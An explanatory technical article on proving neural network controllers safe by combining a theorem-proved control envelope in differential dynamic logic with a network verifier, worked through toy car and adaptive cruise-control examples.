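# Proving neural network controllers safe by checking the network alone against a verified control envelope

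## What is the problem, and what does a reader need to know first?

A neural network controller is a neural network that controls a physical system. At short intervals, it takes in measurements, such as the distance to the car in front, and outputs a command, such as an acceleration. Engineers like these controllers because training can balance goals that are hard to write down as rules, such as passenger comfort and energy use. They can also take up less memory than other controllers. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, originally looked up its turn commands in a huge table, and researchers then proposed a set of neural networks that did the same job in about a thousandth of the space (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*).

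Testing cannot guarantee that a neural network controller is safe, because test drives and simulations cover only the situations somebody tried. A network that does well on average can still give a dangerous command for some inputs. Formal verification aims for a mathematical proof that covers every situation in a stated range. That proof is unusually hard to get for a controller, because safety depends on how the machine moves after each command, and the next command depends on where the machine went. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) splits the proof into two parts. A theorem prover first shows that every controller obeying a permissive set of rules is safe for unlimited time. A network verifier then shows that one particular network obeys those rules.

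### A controller in a loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state $x$ collects whatever matters about it at a given moment, typically positions and speeds. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write one round of control as

$$u_k = N(x_{k-1}), \qquad x_k = P(x_{k-1}, u_k),$$

where $N$ is the network, $u_k$ its command and $P$ the plant. Then the round repeats. The system is safe if no permitted starting state leads to a bad state after any number of rounds. Their plant moves in jumps. A real one moves continuously and follows differential equations between commands, so a proof also has to rule out bad states in the middle of a round.

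*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) explains the basics with a deliberately simple car model. The car moves along a line with a wall at 0, so its position $p$ must stay positive. The controller sets the velocity $v$ instantly, at least once every $T$ seconds. Between commands, the car moves at constant velocity.

To have something to verify, take two one-neuron networks, invented here as illustrations and not drawn from any experiment:

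$$v = -0.5\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(p) \qquad\text{and}\qquad v = -2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(p), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(p) = \max(0, p).$$

Both networks drive the car towards the wall and slow it down as it gets closer. Suppose $T = 1$, a full second passes between commands, and the car starts at $p = 3$. The gentle network, with factor −0.5, outputs a velocity of −1.5, so the car is at 1.5 after one second, then 0.75, then 0.375, and never reaches the wall. The steep network, with factor −2, outputs −6, and the car hits the wall after half a second.

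Two families of analysis already exist for systems like this, and both fall short.

Open-loop analysis looks at the network alone. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) defines it as checking that, for every input in a set $X$, the output stays out of an unsafe set. One could prove, for instance, that the gentle network never commands a speed towards the wall above half the remaining distance per second. This does not settle whether the car is safe, because safety also depends on how often the controller acts. If it acts every second, the car covers at most half the distance before the next command. If it acts only every three seconds, the car can travel one and a half times the distance, so it can hit the wall. The network is the same in both cases, so analysing it alone cannot distinguish them.

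ACAS Xu shows the same gap in a full-scale system. Much of the early verification work on its networks checked single decisions, such as whether the system commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran analysed the closed loop, the controller and aircraft together over time. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that only flies straight, they found cases in which the original system leads to a collision. Four years later, *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, repeats the point that open-loop tools cannot establish safety over time.

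Closed-loop analysis does include the motion. The usual method starts from a set of initial states, computes a set that contains every state the system can be in a moment later, and repeats the step from that new set. The computation has to stop at some point, and the guarantee covers only the time up to then. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition of a friendly competition for such tools, in which the time windows of the twelve benchmarks run from 0.4 to 40 seconds. The cruise-control benchmark covers the 5 seconds after the car in front brakes. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on scaling up this kind of analysis, still has a fixed number of steps in its formal definition of the system. Teuber and colleagues object that the safety of a cruise control should not depend on the length of the trip, which seems hard to dispute.

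Running the computation for longer can fail because the computed sets are approximations that are always slightly too large, and the excess can build up. Suppose the toy car starts with $p$ between 1 and 2 under the gentle network, and the analysis lowers its bound on $p$ by an extra 0.01 each second to stay on the safe side. The true lower bound halves each second and stays positive forever. The computed lower bound runs 1, 0.49, 0.235, 0.108, 0.044, 0.012, and drops below zero at the sixth second. From then on the analysis cannot rule out a crash, although none ever happens. Something similar occurred in the competition's spacecraft-docking benchmark. The simulations looked stable, but the set computed by CORA, one of the four tools, grew out of control and the result was "unknown".

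Schilling and Zimmermann proved that no algorithm can decide, for every network and plant, whether the loop ever reaches a given set of states. This holds even for a trivial plant that copies the network's output into the next state, because a ReLU network in a loop can imitate a general-purpose computer. Checking a single pass through the network against linear conditions on inputs and outputs is decidable, but it is NP-complete and can take a lot of computation in the worst case. A particular system can still be proved safe, but a proof for unlimited time needs some insight into why the system is safe, and forward computation alone will not always supply one.

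### ReLU networks and their verifiers

Most of these networks are ReLU networks. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and replaces the result with 0 if it is negative. The neurons form layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

A neuron of this kind is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to its weighted sum. Once it is fixed which neurons are on, the whole network collapses into a single linear function (linear here allows a constant term). As an example, add a second neuron to the gentle network:

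$$v = -0.5\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(p) + 0.5\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(p-4).$$

For $p \le 0$ both neurons are off and $v = 0$. Between 0 and 4 only one is on and $v = -0.5p$. Above 4 both are on, the terms in $p$ cancel, and $v = -2$. The extra neuron therefore caps the speed at 2, and the graph has three straight pieces. With several inputs, the input space is divided into polytopes (regions with flat sides), and the network is one linear function on each.

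This structure makes exact verification possible, but the number of pieces makes it slow. A network with $n$ neurons has up to $2^n$ on/off patterns. Each ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 neurons, so it has up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or roughly $10^{90}$. Most of them never occur, but the rest are still too many to check one at a time. Many verifiers therefore bound the outputs over a whole input region at once. If the bound excludes the forbidden outputs, the region is verified. If not, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

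In its classic form, a network verifier takes a network and a specification, which combines a linear region of inputs with a linear region of forbidden outputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the convention used in the field's yearly competition, under which the specification describes a counterexample. If no input satisfies the specification, the property holds and the verifier answers "unsatisfiable". Otherwise, the verifier returns an input that breaks the property. It may also run out of time without reaching an answer.

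For the toy car with $T = 1$ a sensible specification is easy to guess. A car at $p$ with velocity $v$ stands at $p + v$ one second later, so the counterexample to look for is

$$p > 0 \;\text{ and }\; p + v \le 0.$$

With the gentle network, $p + v$ equals $0.5p$, which is positive for every positive $p$, so the verifier returns "unsatisfiable". With the speed-limited version, $p + v$ equals $0.5p$ for $p$ up to 4 and $p - 2$ beyond that, which is also always positive. With the steep network, $p + v$ equals $-p$, so every positive position is a counterexample, and the verifier might return $p = 3$, $v = -6$.

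The input region needs to be chosen with care, though. At $p = 0$ the gentle network outputs 0 and $p + v$ is 0, so a specification with $p \ge 0$ would produce a counterexample at the wall. (*VNN-LIB 2.0*, by Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), defines the current specification language, which has both strict and non-strict comparisons.) Checking only $p \ge 0.01$ would exclude that counterexample, but a car that starts at 3 and halves its distance every second is below 0.01 after nine seconds, and the check no longer covers it. A useful region is one that the system never leaves. Finding such a region, and proving that the system stays inside it, requires a different tool.

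### Differential dynamic logic and the control envelope

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for proving statements about hybrid programs, which mix discrete decisions with differential equations. Hybrid programs need only a few constructs. KeYmaera X is the interactive theorem prover for dL.

| Notation | Meaning | In the toy car |
|---|---|---|
| $x := e$ | set $x$ to the value of $e$ | $t := 0$ resets a clock |
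| $x := \ast$ | set $x$ to any real number | $v := \ast$ picks any velocity |
| $?Q$ | go on only if $Q$ is true | $?(p + Tv > 0)$ |
| $x' = f \;\&\; Q$ | let $x$ follow the differential equation for any length of time, as long as $Q$ stays true | $p' = v,\; t' = 1 \;\&\; t \le T$ |
| $\alpha \cup \beta$ | run either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ | not needed |
| $\alpha;\beta$ | run $\alpha$, then $\beta$ | control, then motion |
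| $\alpha^\ast$ | repeat $\alpha$ any number of times, including zero | round after round |
| $[\alpha]\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true after every possible run of $\alpha$ | $[\ldots]\;p > 0$ |

Three of these constructs, $x := \ast$, $\alpha \cup \beta$ and $\alpha^\ast$, are nondeterministic, which means they allow several options without assigning them probabilities. A proof of $[\alpha]\,\varphi$ has to cover all of these options. The differential equation doesn't fix its duration either, so a statement about every run also covers the car at every moment between two commands.

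A failed test $?Q$ discards the run, and $[\alpha]\,\varphi$ only requires $\varphi$ to hold after the runs that remain. The pair $v := \ast;\; ?(p + Tv > 0)$ therefore means "take any velocity that passes the test". However, a program whose tests always fail has no runs, so every statement about all its runs is trivially true. The toy car avoids this problem because standing still ($v = 0$) passes the test whenever $p > 0$.

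That pair of instructions is the toy car's control envelope: a nondeterministic controller that lists every action allowed in each state. Together with the motion it gives the formula that Prebet and colleagues prove in KeYmaera X:

$$T > 0 \land p > 0 \;\rightarrow\; \big[\big(v := \ast;\; ?(p + Tv > 0);\; t := 0;\; \{p' = v,\, t' = 1 \;\&\; t \le T\}\big)^\ast\big]\; p > 0.$$

This means that if the car starts at a positive position, its position stays positive no matter how many times the controller acts, which allowed velocities it picks, or how irregular the gaps between its decisions are, as long as each gap is at most $T$ seconds.

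The proof is by induction and needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every round of control and motion preserves. Here the invariant is $T > 0 \land p > 0$, which holds at the start by assumption. In any round that begins with $p > 0$ and uses a velocity $v$ with $p + Tv > 0$, the car is at $p + sv$ after $s \le T$ seconds. If $v$ is zero or positive, this position is at least $p$. If $v$ is negative, the position is lowest at $s = T$, where it equals $p + Tv$, which the envelope keeps above zero. Either way, the position stays positive throughout the round, so the next round also starts with $p > 0$.

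The argument for one round applies to every round, however many there are, so the result has no time limit. Error doesn't build up because the proof is symbolic throughout and holds for every positive $T$.

A good envelope is also as permissive as its proof allows. The rules "always choose $v = 0$" and "never choose a negative $v$" are both safe, but they would reject the gentle network, which is harmless. A permissive envelope covers many controllers with one proof, and the designer can still train a network for comfort or speed within it.

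What remains is to find out whether a given network belongs to the family. For the toy car the test is

$$p > 0 \;\rightarrow\; p + Tv > 0,$$

with $v$ now the network's output at $p$. (A method called ModelPlex derives the condition on the right from the envelope, with a proof that it is correct.) With $T = 1$, a violation of this test is exactly the counterexample guessed earlier, except that now a proof stands behind it. The gentle network passes and the steep one fails. The timing comes out right as well: for the gentle network $p + Tv$ equals $p(1 - 0.5T)$, which is positive only if $T$ is below 2, so the same network fails when the controller acts every three seconds. Since the test is linear for any fixed $T$, Prebet and colleagues note, most modern network verifiers can run it.

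So the theorem prover handles the differential equations and the unlimited time without using the network's weights, while the verifier checks the weights one decision at a time and needs no model of the motion. Teuber and colleagues published this way of dividing the proof in February 2024 under the name VerSAILLE, and presented it that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In their talk, they framed the problem as whether the system keeps the same safety guarantee when a network replaces the envelope.

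## How does a proven safe envelope become a test for a neural network?

The toy car could set its velocity instantly, which kept its test linear. A real car changes its velocity gradually, so a command that is harmless at first can soon leave the car going too fast to stop in time. Teuber and colleagues use adaptive cruise control to show how a test can catch such commands.

### The cruise-control model

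A front car drives at constant speed. A second car, the ego car, follows it in the same lane, and a network controls its acceleration. The model only tracks relative quantities:

- $p$ is the gap between the cars,
- $v$ is the rate at which the gap changes, so it is negative when the ego car is closing in,
- $a$ is the rate at which $v$ changes.

The network takes $p$ and $v$ as inputs and outputs $a$. Between two commands, the motion follows $p' = v$ and $v' = a$. Braking makes the gap shrink more slowly, so it corresponds to positive $a$. The hardest braking is $a = +B$, and the strongest acceleration towards the front car is $a = -A$.

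The 2024 paper's model has $v' = -a$, with full braking at $-B$, but its safety conditions compute the velocity after $T$ seconds as $v + Ta$, which is correct only if $v' = a$. All formulas below use $v' = a$.

The control envelope offers three actions:

$$\mathit{ctrl} \;\equiv\; a := B \;\;\cup\;\; (a := 0;\; ?C_0) \;\;\cup\;\; (a := \ast;\; ?(-A \le a \le B \,\land\, C_1)).$$

The ego car may always brake with full force. It may hold its relative speed if condition $C_0$ is true, and it may choose any other acceleration within its physical range if $C_1$ is true. The safety statement has the same shape as the toy car's:

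$$p > 0 \land 2Bp \ge v^2 \;\rightarrow\; \big[\big(\mathit{ctrl};\; c := 0;\; \{p' = v,\, v' = a,\, c' = 1 \;\&\; c \le T\}\big)^\ast\big]\; p > 0.$$

The condition on the left is both the starting condition and the invariant. Its second half, $2Bp \ge v^2$, means that the gap is at least as long as the stopping distance. A car that closes in at speed $|v|$ and brakes at $B$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2B)$ before the gap stops shrinking.

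Call the difference $m = 2Bp - v^2$ the slack. It changes at the rate

$$m' = 2Bv - 2va = 2v(B - a).$$

Under full braking the rate is zero, so the slack stays constant and the first action needs no condition. If the car is closing in and brakes less than fully, $v$ is negative and $B - a$ is positive, so the slack shrinks. While the gap is opening, the slack grows or stays the same.

Since the invariant is also the starting condition and contains $p > 0$, the only nontrivial part of the induction is the step for a single round. For this step, KeYmaera X has to show that none of the three actions can violate the invariant, whatever the values of $T$, $A$ and $B$.

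The invariant as printed has a small flaw that affects only states exactly on its edge, where $2Bp = v^2$. For example, if $B = 100$, $p = 0.5$ and $v = -10$, both sides equal 100. Full braking brings the relative speed to zero after 0.1 seconds, when the gap is $0.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 0$. The cars touch, which violates $p > 0$. The strict inequality $2Bp > v^2$ fixes this, because positive slack stays positive under full braking.

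The model also leaves out braking by the front car, so a proof about this model does not cover everyday situations in which the driver ahead brakes.

### The conditions on milder commands

Any command other than full braking may use up slack, and the car is then committed to it for up to $T$ seconds. The two conditions make sure that enough slack is left afterwards. For zero acceleration the gap after $T$ seconds is $p + Tv$ and the velocity has not changed, so

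$$C_0 \;\equiv\; 2B(p + Tv) > v^2.$$

For a general acceleration both values change. The first half of $C_1$ is the same comparison with the new values:

$$2B\big(p + Tv + \tfrac{1}{2}T^2 a\big) > (v + Ta)^2.$$

This checks only the end of the interval, which is usually enough. The slack falls while the gap is closing and does not fall while the gap is opening. So if the gap only closes, only opens, or opens and then closes, the slack is lowest at the beginning or end of the interval, and positive slack at both ends means positive slack throughout.

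The exception is a car that is closing in at the start and brakes hard enough for the gap to be opening again before the interval is over. Its slack is lowest somewhere in the middle, at the moment the relative velocity passes through zero. The gap at that moment is $p - v^2/(2a)$, and it may already be negative. The second half of $C_1$ deals with this:

$$-v > Ta \;\;\lor\;\; v > 0 \;\;\lor\;\; v^2 < 2ap.$$

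Either the car must still be closing in when the interval ends, the gap must already be opening when the interval begins, or the gap must be positive at the turning point.

Suppose $T = 0.1$ and $A = B = 100$, as in the paper's experiments, and the car is at $p = 0.1$ with $v = -4$ and brakes at $a = 75$. After 0.1 seconds the gap is 0.075 and is growing at 3.5, so the command passes the end-of-interval comparison because 12.25 is less than 15. But the relative velocity reached zero after about 0.053 seconds, when the gap was $0.1 - 16/150$, or about $-0.007$. The cars had already collided, though in the equations they then separated again. The extra clause rules out this command because $v^2 = 16$ is not below $2ap = 15$. For this state, the end-of-interval comparison alone would allow any braking above about 67.6, but the car needs more than 80 to avoid a collision.

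The separate action for zero acceleration is redundant with "any acceleration that satisfies $C_1$" except when $v = 0$. A car that keeps pace with the one in front is safe, but with $v = 0$ and $a = 0$ all three parts of the extra clause fail because each uses a strict inequality.

These conditions are about as permissive as they can be. If the slack reaches zero while the car is still closing in, even full braking from then on ends in contact. So within the physical range, the envelope rules out a command only if the cars can collide before the next decision, or if no later braking is sure to keep them apart.

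### ModelPlex and the controller monitor

The envelope is a program that contains arbitrary choices, but a network verifier needs an arithmetic formula over the network's inputs and outputs. ModelPlex converts the program into such a formula. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) designed it to check controllers while they are running, so that a safe fallback can take over when the proof doesn't cover a command. VerSAILLE uses the same formula to check the network before it is switched on.

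The formula has to check the command itself, before the car moves. Checking $p > 0$ cannot prevent a collision, because the condition fails only once the cars have touched. Checking the invariant $2Bp \ge v^2$ is also too late, because once it has failed with the car closing in, the brakes can no longer prevent the collision. Mitsch and Platzer make the same two points about a water tank that must not overflow.

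ModelPlex therefore uses two copies of each variable. $x$ is the value before the controller runs, and $x^+$ is the value just after it runs, before the motion that completes the round. The cruise controller changes only the acceleration, so $p^+ = p$ and $v^+ = v$, and $a^+$ is the new command.

The formal definition needs one more piece of notation. The formula $\langle\alpha\rangle\,\varphi$, the counterpart of $[\alpha]\,\varphi$, means that $\varphi$ is true after at least one run of $\alpha$. It can express that a particular change is among the things the envelope allows. A formula $\zeta_c$ is a correct controller monitor for $\mathit{ctrl}$ if

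$$\zeta_c \;\rightarrow\; \langle \mathit{ctrl} \rangle\,(x_1 = x_1^+ \land \dots \land x_n = x_n^+)$$

is true in every state, where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the variables that the controller writes. In other words, whenever the monitor is true for a pair of old and new values, some run of the envelope leads from the old values to the new ones.

A correct monitor may be stricter than the envelope but never looser, because the implication runs only from the monitor to the envelope. The formula "false", which rejects every command, is also correct, so correctness protects against accidents but does not guarantee that the monitor is useful.

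To find a monitor, ModelPlex starts from the right-hand side, written for the whole loop of control and motion, and simplifies it with the proof rules of dL. Two early steps remove the parts that do not concern the controller. The first reduces the loop to one round, which is enough because one round is a possible run of the loop. The second removes the differential equation, which may run for zero seconds, provided that the state after the controller runs satisfies the condition for motion to start. In the cruise-control model that condition is $c \le T$, which always holds because the clock has just been reset.

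The remaining steps are short enough to do by hand for the toy car, whose envelope was $v := \ast;\; ?(p + Tv > 0)$:

1. The starting point is $\langle v := \ast;\; ?(p + Tv > 0)\rangle\, v = v^+$.
2. "Some run of $v := \ast$" means "some value of $v$", which gives $\exists v\; \langle ?(p + Tv > 0)\rangle\, v = v^+$.
3. A test has a run only if its condition is true, which gives $\exists v\; (p + Tv > 0 \land v = v^+)$.
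4. The equation $v = v^+$ fixes the value of $v$, so the quantifier can go, and $p + Tv^+ > 0$ remains.

This is the condition from the toy example, with the new velocity in place of the old one. Prebet and colleagues give the complete version, which also requires that the controller leaves the position unchanged and that the clock is back at zero.

KeYmaera X automates such steps by trying to prove the starting formula. The proof can't be completed, because the envelope doesn't allow every possible change, and the arithmetic that remains unproved is the monitor. Mitsch and Platzer show how easy it is to make mistakes when reading the conditions off the program by eye. For example, in a monitor that also covers the motion, the instruction $t := 0$ suggests the check $t^+ = 0$, which is wrong because the clock has been running since the reset.

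For the cruise control there is one additional rule. A choice between actions has a suitable run if one of the actions does, so each $\cup$ turns into an "or":

$$a^+ = B \;\;\lor\;\; (a^+ = 0 \land C_0) \;\;\lor\;\; (-A \le a^+ \le B \,\land\, C_1^+),$$

where $C_1^+$ is $C_1$ with $a^+$ in place of $a$. The previous acceleration does not appear anywhere. Whether a command is acceptable depends only on the gap, the relative velocity and the command.

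### One state, worked through

As before, $T = 0.1$ and $A = B = 100$. In this example, the ego car is 5 behind the front car and closing at 25. If the units were metres and seconds, the brakes would be about ten times as strong as gravity, which is unrealistic for an ordinary car but fine for a benchmark. The state is inside the invariant because $v^2 = 625$ is less than $2Bp = 1000$. The monitor gives the following results.

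| Command $a^+$ | Gap after 0.1 s | Velocity after 0.1 s | $2B \times$ gap | Velocity squared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | −25 | 500 | 625 | rejected |
| 20 | 2.6 | −23 | 520 | 529 | rejected |
| 50 | 2.75 | −20 | 550 | 400 | accepted |
| 100 | 3 | −15 | 600 | 225 | accepted |

The extra clause has no effect here because the car is still closing in after 0.1 seconds in every row. The slack in the last row is 375, the same as at the start, as expected under full braking.

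None of these commands causes a collision within the 0.1 seconds. With zero acceleration, the cars are still 2.5 apart at the next decision, but the ego car then needs a distance of 3.125 to lose its closing speed. Braking at 20 also leaves slightly too little distance.

The boundary is where the two sides of the comparison are equal:

$$200\,(2.5 + 0.005a) = (-25 + 0.1a)^2, \quad\text{or}\quad 0.01a^2 - 6a + 125 = 0.$$

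The solution within the car's range is $a \approx 21.6$, and the monitor accepts every command above it, up to 100.

The braking the monitor requires depends strongly on the gap. At the same closing speed of 25, a gap of 4 requires braking of more than about 60. At a gap of 3.125, the car is on the edge of the invariant and only full braking is allowed. Zero acceleration is allowed once the gap exceeds 5.625, and beyond 9.125 the car may accelerate towards the front car as hard as it can. So the network has a lot of freedom over most of the state space and almost none near the edge.

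### The query

Checking a single command against a monitor takes little computation. One inserts the numbers and evaluates the formula, and the work grows only in proportion to the formula's length. But checking a network in advance means checking the commands it would give in every relevant state, and there are infinitely many such states.

The relevant states are the ones inside the invariant. Outside it the envelope comes with no guarantee, and a car that starts inside never leaves as long as its commands pass the monitor. The network should therefore satisfy

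$$\text{invariant} \;\rightarrow\; \text{monitor}$$

for every input, with $a^+$ equal to the network's output at $(p, v)$. Since network verifiers search for counterexamples, VerSAILLE gives them the negation:

$$\text{invariant} \;\land\; \lnot\,\text{monitor}.$$

If no input satisfies this query, the loop of network and car is safe for unlimited time, by induction over the rounds.

Written out for the cruise control, the negation turns each "or" of the monitor into an "and". A counterexample is a state with $p > 0$ and $2Bp \ge v^2$ in which all three of the following are true:

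- $a^+ \ne B$, so the network is not braking fully.
- $a^+ \ne 0$, or $2B(p + Tv) \le v^2$.
- The output is outside the physical range, or the end-of-interval comparison fails, or the car reverses its relative motion and the gap is gone at the turning point ($-v \le Ta^+$, $v \le 0$ and $v^2 \ge 2a^+p$).

The toy car's query was a pair of linear inequalities, but even this small model leads to a query with squared terms, a product of the network's output and the gap, and several nested layers of "and" and "or".

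Two simple networks, invented for illustration, show what the query can and can't detect. The first always outputs 50. This is safe at $p = 5$ and $v = -25$. At $p = 4$ with the same velocity, the state is still inside the invariant (800 against 625), but after 0.1 seconds the comparison is 350 against 400, which is outside it, so the verifier finds a counterexample. The second network always outputs 100. It passes because full braking is always allowed, but it is useless as a cruise control because it drops further and further behind. The query checks only safety, so producing a useful controller is left to training.

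A network that brakes at 95 in an emergency also fails, even if it brakes at the right time, because close enough to the edge of the invariant, the monitor accepts only commands very near 100. Whoever trains the network has to make sure it brakes fully there.

The query in the paper also limits the gap to between 0 and 100 and the relative velocity to between −200 and 200. Teuber and colleagues add such ranges because a network has usually seen only a limited range of values in training and can't be expected to give sensible outputs far outside it. The invariant then removes a little over half of the rectangle formed by these two ranges. For instance, even at a gap of 100, a car closing faster than about 141 can't brake in time. Some of the excluded states are harmless. A gap of 1 that is opening at 20 fails $2Bp \ge v^2$, because squaring the velocity removes its direction. The exclusion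 only matters for a car that starts in such a state, since a car that starts inside the invariant and obeys the monitor never reaches one.

The ranges limit the guarantee. In logical terms, they add at the end of each round a test that discards every run in which a value has left its range. If the ego car falls more than 100 behind, for example, the proof no longer applies to it.

### What T means, and what happens after retraining

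$T$ limits the time between two decisions, not how long the system is proven safe. It appears in the program as $c \le T$, a condition on a clock that resets to zero in every round, and the star around the whole program allows any number of rounds. With $T = 0.1$ seconds, an hour's drive contains at least 36,000 decisions, and the theorem covers it just as it covers a drive of one second.

A larger $T$ makes the monitor stricter, because each command stays in effect for longer. In the worked state, zero acceleration is unacceptable at $T = 0.1$. The limit for this command is 0.075 seconds. If the controller acted at least every 0.07 seconds, the command would pass, because the gap could shrink to no less than 3.25 before the next decision and the car needs 3.125 to stop closing in. A network that passes for $T = 0.1$ can therefore run on faster hardware without a new check, but it would need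 one for hardware that sometimes takes 0.2 seconds.

The invariant and the monitor depend only on the car's motion and the envelope, so retraining the network doesn't change them. Teuber and colleagues therefore analyse the cruise-control model once and use the same formulas for each network they train. After retraining, only the network verifier has to run again.

The proof treats the constants $T$, $A$ and $B$ as symbols, so a car with weaker brakes needs a different number in the query and another run of the verifier, but no new proof in KeYmaera X. If the motion itself changes, for example because the front car may brake, the old invariant no longer guarantees the ego car's safety, and somebody has to find and prove a new envelope.

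Creating the envelope is the part of the method that takes human insight. Teuber and colleagues mention that envelopes can also come from a synthesis tool called CESAR or from the literature, which already contains proved envelopes for systems as complicated as aircraft collision avoidance.

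## Why does a test of single decisions prove safety for all time?

The query covers one decision at a time, yet the answer "unsatisfiable" settles a drive of any length. Teuber and colleagues justify that step with a theorem. Write $\varphi$ for the starting condition, $\psi$ for the safety condition, $\mathit{plant}$ for the motion between commands and $g$ for the network. The theorem has five assumptions:

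- The envelope is safe. In symbols, the contract $\varphi \rightarrow [(\mathit{ctrl};\mathit{plant})^\ast]\,\psi$ is valid, meaning true in every state.
- $\zeta_c$ is a correct controller monitor for $\mathit{ctrl}$.
- $\zeta_s$ is an inductive invariant of the envelope's system. It holds in every starting state, and every round of $\mathit{ctrl};\mathit{plant}$ preserves it.
- The network reads and sets the same variables as the envelope, and its activation functions come from a broad class that includes ReLU and sigmoid.
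- A sound verifier answers "unsatisfiable" to the query $\zeta_s \land \lnot\zeta_c$ on $g$.

Then the formula

$$\varphi \rightarrow [(\alpha_g;\mathit{plant})^\ast]\,\psi$$

is valid, where $\alpha_g$ is a program that behaves exactly like $g$. This is the original contract with the network in place of the envelope.

The theorem requires the verifier to be sound, meaning that it never returns "unsatisfiable" when a counterexample exists. The verifier doesn't have to be complete. An incomplete verifier may fail to approve a network that has no counterexample, but if it is sound, it won't approve a network that has one. NCubeV is complete for this query, so it doesn't have this limitation. A timeout doesn't show whether a counterexample exists.

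The cruise-control contract meets the first assumption only with the strict invariant $2Bp > v^2$. Switching to it doesn't require rerunning the verifier, because the strict invariant only removes states from the search, which can't create a solution if the query had none.

### Writing the network as a program

The theorem's conclusion is a formula of differential dynamic logic, a logic about hybrid programs. So the proof first needs a hybrid program that does what the network does.

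Teuber and colleagues begin with a formula $\kappa_g$ that is true exactly when the new values are the network's outputs for the old ones. For the gentle toy network, $v = -0.5\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(p)$, it looks like this:

$$\kappa_g \;\equiv\; \exists h\;\big(\,((p > 0 \land h = p) \lor (p \le 0 \land h = 0)) \;\land\; v^+ = -0.5\,h\,\big).$$

The helper variable $h$ holds the neuron's output. A bigger network needs more helper variables, but the construction stays the same, neuron by neuron and layer by layer. The program then guesses an output, tests the guess and adopts it:

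$$\alpha_g \;\equiv\; v^+ := \ast;\;\; ?\kappa_g;\;\; v := v^+.$$

Teuber and colleagues call this program the nondeterministic mirror of the network. The name is slightly misleading, because the program is nondeterministic only in how it is written. At $p = 3$ the first instruction may pick any real number, but only $-1.5$ passes the test, and the logic discards all other runs.

The definition also requires that for every input some output makes $\kappa_g$ true, so the test never discards every run. Networks meet this condition automatically because they always produce an output.

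The proof uses only the fact that the mirror exists, so nobody has to write out the mirror of a network with hundreds of neurons or load it into KeYmaera X.

### One round, then every round

A program $\alpha$ refines a program $\beta$ if, from the current state, $\beta$ can reach every state that $\alpha$ can reach. So if $\beta$ can reach only safe states, the same is true of $\alpha$. The central step of the proof shows that the mirror refines the envelope in every state inside the invariant.

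In the cruise control example, let $T = 0.1$ and $A = B = 100$. Suppose the gap is 5, the relative velocity is −25, and the network outputs 50.

1. The state is inside the invariant, since $625 < 1000$.
2. The mirror sets $a^+ = 50$, the only value that passes its test.
3. The verifier has ruled out every input that is inside the invariant and leads to a rejected command. So the monitor is true for this state and this command.
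4. Because the monitor is correct, the envelope has a run that produces the same command in the same state. Here it is the action "any acceleration that satisfies $C_1$".
5. The two systems are now in identical states, and the same differential equations apply to both. Any motion of the network's car is therefore a possible motion of the envelope's car. After 0.1 seconds the gap is 2.75 and the velocity −20.
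6. Every round of the envelope's system preserves the invariant, so the new state is inside it as well ($400 < 550$).

Step 6 ends with the condition that step 1 needs, which allows the same argument to run again for the next decision. For the induction, the claim is that after $n$ rounds the network's system is in a state that the envelope's system can also reach, and that this state satisfies $\zeta_s$ and $\psi$. With $n = 0$ nothing has moved yet, and the claim follows from the starting condition. The six steps carry it from $n$ to $n + 1$. (The printed proof lists only $\zeta_s$ and $\psi$ in the induction hypothesis and then also uses the fact that the envelope can reach the state. Adding this to the hypothesis costs nothing, because the steps establish it anyway.)

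The proof that the envelope preserves its invariant already covers the hard parts of the motion. The six steps reuse that result, so they don't involve solving a differential equation for the network.

The same induction appears in work that doesn't involve neural networks. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) computes reachable sets over a finite time to find a set of states that the system never leaves under a suitable family of commands, then concludes by induction that the system is safe for all $t \ge 0$. It is difficult to follow a system indefinitely with such set computations, but here they only have to establish the invariant.

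Matching the network's variables to the envelope's can take some work. Prebet and colleagues study a highway car whose network outputs scores for braking, idling and accelerating, but their envelope sets an acceleration. They wrote a second controller program that picks the action with the highest score and turns it into an acceleration. They proved in KeYmaera X that the system with this program refines the original one, apart from the three extra variables. The two refinement proofs ran in about seven seconds, and the safety proof for the new system took a little over one. They also had to simplify the test, because the invariant included clock values and accelerations that the network never receives. KeYmaera X checked that the simplified test was equivalent to the original under stated assumptions about the software around the network.

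### Why the invariant belongs to the envelope

The test can ignore everything outside $\zeta_s$ because a car whose commands pass never gets there. Each round relies only on what earlier rounds have established, so the argument isn't circular.

An arbitrary set of states would not do. Consider another invented network for the toy car, again with $T = 1$:

$$v = -0.5 - 0.5\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(p - 1).$$

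For $p \ge 1$ this is the same as the gentle network, $v = -0.5p$. Below 1 the car moves towards the wall at a constant speed of 0.5. A query that covers only $p \ge 1$ has no solution, because $p + v = 0.5p$ is positive there. But a car that starts at 3 is at 1.5 after one second, 0.75 after two and 0.25 after three, and it hits the wall during the fourth. The query's result is correct for $p \ge 1$, but the car leaves that region within two seconds.

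The set $p > 0$ avoids this problem because every velocity the envelope allows keeps the car inside the set, and this is known before anyone trains a network. One could instead look for an invariant of the particular network's own loop. That would require analysing the network and the motion together, which the method is meant to avoid, and repeating the analysis after each retraining.

In many states outside the invariant, no output can prevent a collision. For example, at a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 40, the car needs a distance of 8 to stop. If the query included such states, a network would fail unless it braked with exactly full force in them, even though full braking would not prevent the collision.

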